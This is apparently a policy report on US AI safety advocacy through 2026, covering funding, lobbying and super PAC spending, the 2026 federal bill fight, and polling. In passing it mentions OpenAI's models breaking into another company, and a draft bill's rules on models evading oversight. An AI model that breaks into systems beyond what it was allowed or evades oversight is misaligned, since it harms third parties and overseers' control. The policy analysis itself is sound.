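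Green-Lowe's own account partly supports their criticism. The four founders were volunteers with no political experience, most of the original volunteers left soon after the first professionals arrived, and the team reached full strength only in January 2025. He also recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and that finding staff was harder than finding money. Those donations are inconsistent with a general refusal to fund advocacy. In 2025 funders became less willing to support either political work in general or this group in particular, and his evidence does not show which.

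Readers of the appeal offered two more theories. A government-relations specialist suggested that press stories linking advocacy groups to their donors had made prominent donors nervous, but didn't know whether this had affected the centre's funders. Another reader suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported the centre.

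### Why the opening of 2023 closed

Money is one explanation. Anton Leicht, the researcher who had praised the AI safety institutes, offers another in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. He thinks advocates owed their early successes to first impressions, an advantage they could have only once and have now used up. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI, and the experts who explained it to them also warned them about it. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before founding the country's AI safety institute and hosting the first AI safety summit.

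Two years later, Leicht argues, politicians knew more about AI but overestimated how much they knew. Their aides could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill of 2024, so an adviser who had once seemed neutral now looked like any other lobbyist.

Opponents had also organised by then. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The companies argued that strict rules would let China overtake the United States in AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, but now said he needed to know what harm a law would prevent before legislating. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported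 that lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of legislation to the industry's campaign.

Lieu's change of mind fits Leicht's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials had heard both sides and found the danger less pressing than advocates claimed. Senator Todd Young told Politico that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they became with the steps government had already taken. Lieu's question was a reasonable one to ask about the models of 2024.

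In his December 2024 essay, Leicht himself put more weight on this problem. ChatGPT created political interest in AI before the most dangerous capabilities existed, and he thought this interest was too limited to support what advocates demanded. The rules would immediately burden companies with paperwork, but would protect the public only from disasters that had not yet happened. To justify such rules, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, and their caveats got lost in short meetings. Some officials came away believing that AI would soon help people design pathogens. When later studies found limited risk from the models available at the time, the advocates lost credibility.

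Leicht would have spent that period building institutions and saved the fight over binding rules for later. The weakness of his argument, which he acknowledges, is that it assumes visible, medium-sized harms will come before catastrophic ones. If AI went from harmless to disastrous in one jump, advocates who had waited to push for binding rules would be too late.

Green-Lowe drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his view, Congress panicked in spring 2023, and the movement wasted the chance because it had no concrete policy to offer and no network to push one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework that September but had not turned it into a bill by May 2025.

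The first half of that explanation is doubtful. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND think tank, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023, within a month of the pause letter. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. So a concrete policy existed at the right time, although it was not yet a bill. Green-Lowe's point about the missing network is more convincing, because someone still needed to find sponsors for the plan.

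### Party labels and paid fellows

Leicht also blames party politics. Republicans treated AI safety as a Biden-era policy and punished it, while Democrats never cared enough to campaign on it. He notes that few of them objected when Vance dismissed the subject in Paris. The movement had no popular base to rely on instead. It grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and chose to persuade elites. Leicht argues that renaming the cause "AI security" would not help because officials would see the same people making the same requests.

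Events in 2026 count against part of this. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, but Lau and colleagues report that after the party's November victory, incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. The Trump administration, despite its contempt for the safety movement, restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials may ignore particular advocates because of a party label, but they evidently can still act on a danger they recognise themselves.

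Politico's 2023 article complained instead that the movement had too much influence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had in effect created a year earlier, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

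Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw Congress away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also expected it to favour licences that only a few large companies could obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because the fellows' original backer had ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, which new laws would affect. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

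Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it said in the same document that it welcomed ideological diversity. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said his fellow worked mostly on biotechnology.

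Politico showed that people paid by the network worked in important offices, but it had much less evidence of what they changed there. Photographs showed two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and an Open Philanthropy web page mentioned drafting legislation as part of the job.

Advocates can have good access to lawmakers without getting laws passed, because the two depend on different people. One sympathetic senator is enough to get a proposal written, but passing it takes the votes of dozens of others, who have their own advisers and voters. When Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September 2023, Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that Alstott and other witnesses had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". Romney and three colleagues produced a two-page framework the following April and a bill in December 2024, 15 months after the hearing. Green-Lowe notes that the bill covered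 only misuse connected with weapons of mass destruction. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Politico's figures also support Green-Lowe's complaint about funding. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million in two grants to a think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is about 60 times the annual budget that the Center for AI Policy needed to survive. The comparison is loose, because the think tank studies more than AI catastrophes. Still, the movement's largest donor was clearly willing to pay for influence in Washington, and it preferred to fund experts rather than lobbyists.

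Borderlon, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Critics were suspicious of this lobbying too, seeing it as a smokescreen that would help prevent regulation and competition.

### Turning down federal safety rules in 2026

When a serious federal safety bill finally appeared, leading safety groups opposed it. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main rules. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of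 a model evading oversight. They would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Auditors licensed by CAISI would check them twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft's mandatory private audits under a small federal office resembled the Center for AI Policy's central proposal, although the draft gave the office no clear power to block a release. State law was a more certain source. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found that the draft copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from California's 2025 frontier law. Leicht had warned advocates against using political capital on state bills, which he thought were unlikely to matter much, but California's law supplied text for a federal draft within a year.

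In exchange, the draft included preemption, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a large safety-minded advocacy group, began advertising against the idea in Trahan's district three days before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said in MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* that Congress could pass safeguards without removing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that he liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he too rejected accepting preemption in return.

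Opposition spread far beyond AI safety advocates. More than 130 organisations, including unions and consumer groups, signed a letter to congressional leaders (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They conceded that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" but said Congress could pass those separately. They asked for a strong federal "floor" that states could build on (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Another letter came from 203 state legislators in 42 states (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). The trade group NetChoice objected to the audits, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

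Leicht gives the fullest criticism of the refusal in *The Flood*. He thinks the safety groups made two bets. They expected growing public concern to bring a better offer later, and they stayed loyal to the coalition that had defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Child-safety groups and unions in that coalition would never trade state powers for rules about frontier models. Leicht calls neither bet unreasonable, but he worries that other politicians have learned that anyone who proposes an unusual compromise on AI safety can expect hostile advertisements. He admits that he liked the draft and that it was almost certainly never going to pass, so the refusal probably did little harm in the short run.

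Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but concludes that it would have done more harm than good as written. He objects to the word "regulating", which courts could read as covering either state laws that mention AI development or state laws that control it in practice. Bullock expects courts to choose the second reading. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state law on chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

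He also feared losing the stronger state laws he expected between 2027 and 2029. He thought most of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if its sponsors limited preemption to the existing state frontier laws and similar ones. But he criticised people who rejected the bill out of hand, because without a statute, officials would keep improvising as they had with Fable 5.

The offer did improve. In July the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should survive, which is the "floor" that opponents had requested in June.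 Their resistance may have helped, but the election 16 days earlier, which gave her party both chambers, could alone explain the change. The groups that waited got a better offer, but by the end of November she had not released the full text and there was still no federal law.

### What these accounts predict for employees of AI companies

The explanations have different implications for whether a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* should do better than its predecessors. There is most reason for optimism if advocates had little influence because the dangers were invisible or because of industry opposition.

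| Explanation for past failure | Would an employees' letter do better? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Funders neglected direct lobbying | No | Someone still has to follow the letter up in congressional offices |
| Officials no longer needed experts to explain AI | Possibly | Employees may know things about unreleased models that officials do not |
| Advocates demanded rules before the danger was visible | Yes | The signers could point to a recent break-in by OpenAI's models |
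| Advocates had no bill or political network ready | No | The letter asks for support for "tools" and offers no legal text |
| AI safety had become tied to Democrats and effective altruism | Probably not | Critics already associate staff at the leading laboratories with effective altruism |
| Industry lobbied against regulation | Partly | OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, but IBM and Meta led the 2024 campaign |
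| The safety coalition will not give up state laws | No | The same dispute returns as soon as Congress writes a bill |

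## Lobbying and campaign money: what the disclosures show

Companies and campaign groups have to report part of what they spend on politics, so if industry lobbying explains why Congress passed no law on frontier AI, public records should contain some of the evidence.

### What the law makes public

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations with their own lobbyists and firms that lobby for clients register with Congress and report every quarter. Each report lists the total spent or earned, the lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills they raised, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not break down the total by subject or show which side the client took. For example, OpenAI lobbied on AI safety oversight between July and September 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), but the disclosure entry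 alone does not show whether the company wanted more oversight or less.

Election spending is disclosed under different rules from lobbying. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for election spending whose original source is hidden.

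Both disclosure systems miss much of what advocates' donors pay for and some of the industry's best access. Neither covers research grants or fellowships, so both omit Open Philanthropy's $97 million for Georgetown's technology think tank and the salaries of Horizon's fellows in Congress. The lobbying law also generally exempts people if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client. A scientist who briefs a senator twice a year does not have to register, nor does a chief executive who telephones the president. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen also sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

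### Lobbying totals and a misleading ratio

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put those three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million, but the figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the three published figures add up to less than the reported total. POGO probably included something extra, such as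 spending reported separately by outside firms the companies had hired.

Figures for safety groups are older and come mostly from websites that compile the filings. Legis1, a legislative data service, covers Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, and Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* covers a smaller group. The least reliable figure is in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, because the wiki's own automated check could not confirm it.

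| Organisation | Federal lobbying | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Gold |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September 2026 | Infobae |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September 2026 | Infobae |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September 2026 | Infobae |
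| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81 million | April 2024 to early 2026 | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Policy | $483,720 | December 2023 to March 2025 | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | About $420,000 | 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| Encode AI | $90,000 | Three filings | Congress.wiki |

Eight large technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. That is about 169 times the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $420,000, though the ratio compares eight firms with a single group.

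But the $71 million includes $8.3 million from ByteDance, which was fighting over the future of TikTok. It also includes $26.29 million from Meta, which lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes and privacy as well as AI, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes. OpenAI, whose whole business is AI, spent just under $3 million that year, about seven times as much as the Action Fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation averaged roughly $1.4 million a year. If its spending also counts on the safety side, OpenAI's lead falls to about 1.6 to 1. The ratio can therefore fall almost anywhere between 1.6 to 1 and 169 to 1, depending on which organisations are counted.

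Not all company money was spent opposing safety rules. Anthropic accounted for 36 percent of the $5.79 million. AI safety standards were among its main lobbying subjects in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and it has supported state laws that require developers to be more open. It also lobbied on export controls and on who should pay for data centres' electricity, so not all of its spending was on safety.

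The industry's advantage in number of lobbyists is harder to discount. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet alone. Legis1 lists three for the Center for AI Policy, including Green-Lowe. Many of the 324 never discuss catastrophic risk, but they already know the staff whom a safety group would have to meet for the first time.

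Much of the AI companies' own lobbying is recent. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023 and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $120,000. Anthropic's quarterly spending has since grown about 42-fold. Other industries also lobbied on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 26 percent of all federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2020.

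### The super PACs of 2026

Election money was much more evenly divided. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) traced $100 million of the network's money to Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in OpenAI, and $25 million to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. The network had one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption.

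The rival network, Public First, wanted stricter regulation. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. By June 2026 its side had received $20 million from Anthropic and millions more from undisclosed donors, so safety advocates who criticise the industry's dark money also depend on some.

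Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 had won when the report appeared, with two races still undecided.

Those are success rates of 59 and 85 percent, but they are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it. It spent an average of $1.1 million per candidate, while Public First spent an average of $3.7 million. Both groups largely stayed out of general elections (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), so much of their influence would have been in the primaries.

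The best-known contest was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Nobody knows how he would have done if both groups had stayed out. According to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the advertising seemed mainly to raise his profile in a crowded race.

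The winning side then lost donations because of his defeat. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

Leading the Future's worst loss was in South Carolina, where Republican Senator Darline Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit reported that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Miller and colleagues found that a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Public First's money probably mattered more to Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won a primary in which the group spent more than $1.6 million on her.

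Winning candidates don't always do what the groups that backed them want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

A super PAC can also influence politicians it never spends money against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, argues that Leading the Future's threats were meant to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* gives a possible example. Soon after the first advertisements against Bores, reports emerged that New York's governor might weaken his bill. The timing fits Haworth's theory, but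 the governor was also hearing from companies directly. If the threats did deter members of Congress from introducing bills, election reports would not show it.

### How often money decides policy

Political scientists have studied lobbying on many issues besides AI, and their results are less dramatic than the spending totals. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues published the most relevant study, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, in 2009. To avoid picking only famous disputes, they chose lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked what each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues from the end of the Clinton presidency and the start of George W. Bush's. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified who was on each side, and followed the issues for up to four years.

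Policy stayed the same on roughly 70 percent of the issues after two years and roughly 60 percent after four. When it did change, it usually changed substantially. Resources were a poor predictor of which side won. Correlations between measures of money and the outcome were generally below 0.2 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the side with more lobbying money won only about half the time. Support from senior government officials was a much better predictor.

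The researchers had two explanations for the weak relationship. First, rich and poor organisations often fight on the same side, as Anthropic and small safety groups sometimes do, so the sides' resources are more equal than those of individual organisations. Second, existing policy reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, who now only need to defend it. The second explanation means money may matter more than the correlations suggest. The study also predates super PACs, which court decisions made possible in 2010.

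Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), finding that the views of middle-income people had almost no independent effect on whether policy changes were adopted, while the affluent and interest groups both had clear effects. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile. They then used one statistical model to test how those two groups' views and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups related to whether the change happened within four years. A change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, compared with about 45 percent for one that four in five supported.

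The main criticism is that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. That is a small advantage, but it does not refute the separate finding about interest groups. The data are also weak evidence about billionaires, because a household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars.

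The two big studies both show that policy change is hard. Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

### Whether money explains the missing law

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, told the Financial Times that the industry's lobbying campaign aimed as much to deter regulation as to win government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which gives a fuller account of the interview, reports that she blames lobbying for Washington's reliance on informal signals instead of enforceable rules. She also concedes that the industry lost badly when it asked Congress to stop state AI laws.

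The companies most opposed to state regulation had money and a friendly White House, yet they lost the 2025 Senate vote 99 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that money buys AI policy. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* notes that later attempts at preemption failed too. Neither side has won the new federal law it wanted, as Baumgartner and colleagues' results would predict. Safety advocates lose more from this stalemate, because congressional inaction gives them nothing they asked for but suits companies that want no federal duties.

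The timing also suggests that the newest money was not the main cause. Congress failed to legislate in 2023, when Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz were barely lobbying and Leading the Future did not exist. Lobbying by older companies is a more plausible cause. Meta spent $5.1 million and IBM $1.6 million in the third quarter of that year, and both later helped lead the campaign against strict AI rules.

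The difficulty of passing any new law explains the lack of a statute better than industry money does, though the money adds to that difficulty. Opponents of a bill need only 41 senators to sustain a filibuster. NDTV Profit quotes Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, as saying that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Donors can therefore benefit without winning over Congress as a whole. A field experiment found that donors get meetings with more senior people in congressional offices, and a few meetings may be enough to slow a bill that was already short of votes.

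The Senate's rules cannot explain weak action by the executive branch, where the president can sign an order alone. Legal doubts help explain why Trump's June order was voluntary. But he had canceled a stronger draft in May after private appeals, which would not have to appear in a lobbying report. Personal access to the president probably mattered more in that decision than any sum in the disclosures.

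## Surveys: broad public support that long carried little weight

Elected officials also need votes, and public opinion seemed to put advocates in a strong position. Since 2023, polls have regularly found that most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it. In a Pew survey of 11,201 adults in the summer of 2023, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

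The result that advocates quote most often comes from a 2025 Gallup survey. It asked adults whether the government should prioritize "maintain[ing] rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. Longterm Wiki dates the interviews to between 25 April and 5 May, shortly before the House voted to stop states regulating AI.

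Opinion was much the same in early 2026. Between 17 and 23 February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

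The public also preferred mandatory rules to the voluntary kind that Trump's June 2026 order set up. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 65 percent of voters wanted mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent wanted voluntary review. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so it had an interest in the result, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 43-point margin, since neutral pollsters found similar attitudes.

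### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters tested the 2023 pause letter's main request within weeks of its publication. YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause, depending on how it framed the question. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version. *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* reports their estimates of 51 percent support, a slim majority, and 25 percent opposition.

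Gallup's 80 percent also depends on its wording. Gallup asked about keeping rules, although little was left to keep after Trump revoked the main federal duty on frontier developers three months earlier. It did not ask which rules people had in mind, and some may have cared mostly about data security, which the question combined with AI safety. In the same survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54 percent said the government should write rules for private companies, and 53 percent said companies should write shared rules together (people could apparently choose more than one answer). When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72 percent chose independent experts and 48 percent chose the government.

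Mentioning China makes people more willing to develop AI quickly. In a 2024 survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but half still preferred limits.

Many voters want both safety and American leadership. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,299 registered voters polled in March 2025 preferred stricter rules even if those made American companies less competitive. But most also wanted the United States to keep its lead, so senators could accurately quote this poll either for or against an audit law.

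Public support for AI limits holds up fairly well when people hear the objections, at least for the proposals tested. Researchers at the University of Maryland show respondents arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. After hearing them, 74 percent favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81 percent in 2024. *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, by Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, reports similar support for seven proposals that Congress and the executive branch were considering. But the subjects of those proposals included election deepfakes and bias in algorithms, which are easier to picture than a model escaping human control.

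### Why 80 percent support can be worth less than 45 percent

Polls like these measure which side people take. A politician also has to know the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects how people vote.

Suppose 80 percent of the 100,000 voters in a congressional district support an AI audit law, but only 2 percent will choose a candidate because of it. A candidate who backs the law can gain at most 2,000 votes. If those 2,000 people split the same way as everyone else, she gains 1,600 votes and loses 400, a net gain of 1,200.

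Now suppose that 45 percent support a ban on new data centres, everyone else opposes it, and 20 percent, or 20,000 voters, will choose a candidate based on it. If those voters split like the district as a whole, backing the ban would gain her 9,000 votes and lose her 11,000. But people who want to stop a project near their homes often care more than people who would mildly welcome it. If three-quarters of the 20,000 favour the ban, she gains 15,000 votes and loses 5,000. That is a net gain of 10,000, more than eight times what she got from the audit law, even though most of the district disagrees with her.

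Low salience would explain why Congress passed no safety rules even though 80 percent of the public favoured them. It also fits Gilens and Page's finding that even very popular policy changes failed more often than not.

It is harder to say how salient AI has become, because the answer depends heavily on the question. For its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks people, without giving them a list of issues, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters could rate each of 16 named issues as very important. An AP-NORC poll, described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, covered priorities for the next Congress. The midterm exit poll, reported by Crowell & Moring, measured how far AI and data centres together had affected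 people's votes.

| Survey | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–September 2026 | Name the most important problem, unprompted | 1 percent or less named advancing technology, every month |
| Pew, October 2026 | Rate each issue's importance to their vote | 44 percent: very important |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Rate priorities for Congress | About 40 percent: new AI laws a high priority |
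| Exit poll, November 2026 | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote for Congress | 56 percent: a crucial or major factor |

Gallup's figure is probably a little too low, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment". But it stayed at 1 percent or less in August and September, even after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into another company. The incident alarmed people who follow AI, but hardly anyone else named technology as the country's main problem.

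AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues in Pew's poll, at 44 percent, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84 percent. In his post-election episode, Wiblin guessed that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the vote against Republicans, which seems high by comparison. But Pew polled before the election and asked about data centres separately.

Democrats and Republicans also differ more on how much AI matters to their vote than on whether they want safety rules. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to choose safety rules on Gallup's 2025 question, but 20 points more likely to call AI very important to their vote on Pew's (54 percent to 34 percent). Republican members of Congress therefore had less to fear from ignoring the issue, and advocates need Republican votes to get any bill past a filibuster or a veto.

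### What the exit poll measured

The 56 percent figure is the best evidence that AI had begun to affect elections. A year earlier, after Democrats had done well in states with many new data centres, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll yet showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

Lau and colleagues credit the finding to NBC and say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations, so the CBS figure may come from the same interviews as NBC's.

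Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and most named several. Roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When they had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

The bigger problem is that the question combined AI with data centres. Voters could call the pair a major factor because they feared superintelligence, because their electricity bills had risen, or because a developer wanted to build near their homes. Local campaigns were mostly about the last two concerns. *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (Desjardins and Anderson) describes objections to noise, falling property values, and energy and water use. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, but these measures concerned what companies could build,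 so they are weak evidence of demand for rules on what AI models may do.

Opposition to data centres also grew very fast. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split, with 44 percent in support. By October 2026, according to Pew, 61 percent of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8 percent liked such politicians. New construction projects are a simpler explanation for this rapid change than fear of losing control of AI, which is an unlikely cause because surveys had been finding general worry about AI for years.

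The two issues may still overlap. CBS found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while people who thought AI would help society were more open to one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when respondents could choose standards instead. Some people who say they want a ban may therefore want more control over the industry, and choose a ban because pollsters usually offer no other form of control.

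CBS reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed a new one in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue mattered less to them than party. A politician could also satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about frontier models. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would protect households from the cost of powering data centres, as Crowell & Moring note. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who won a House seat by campaigning against local data centres, went further and called for a pause on AI development. If other members also link data centres to AI development, local anger could help advocates, but the exit poll cannot show how many voters would follow them.

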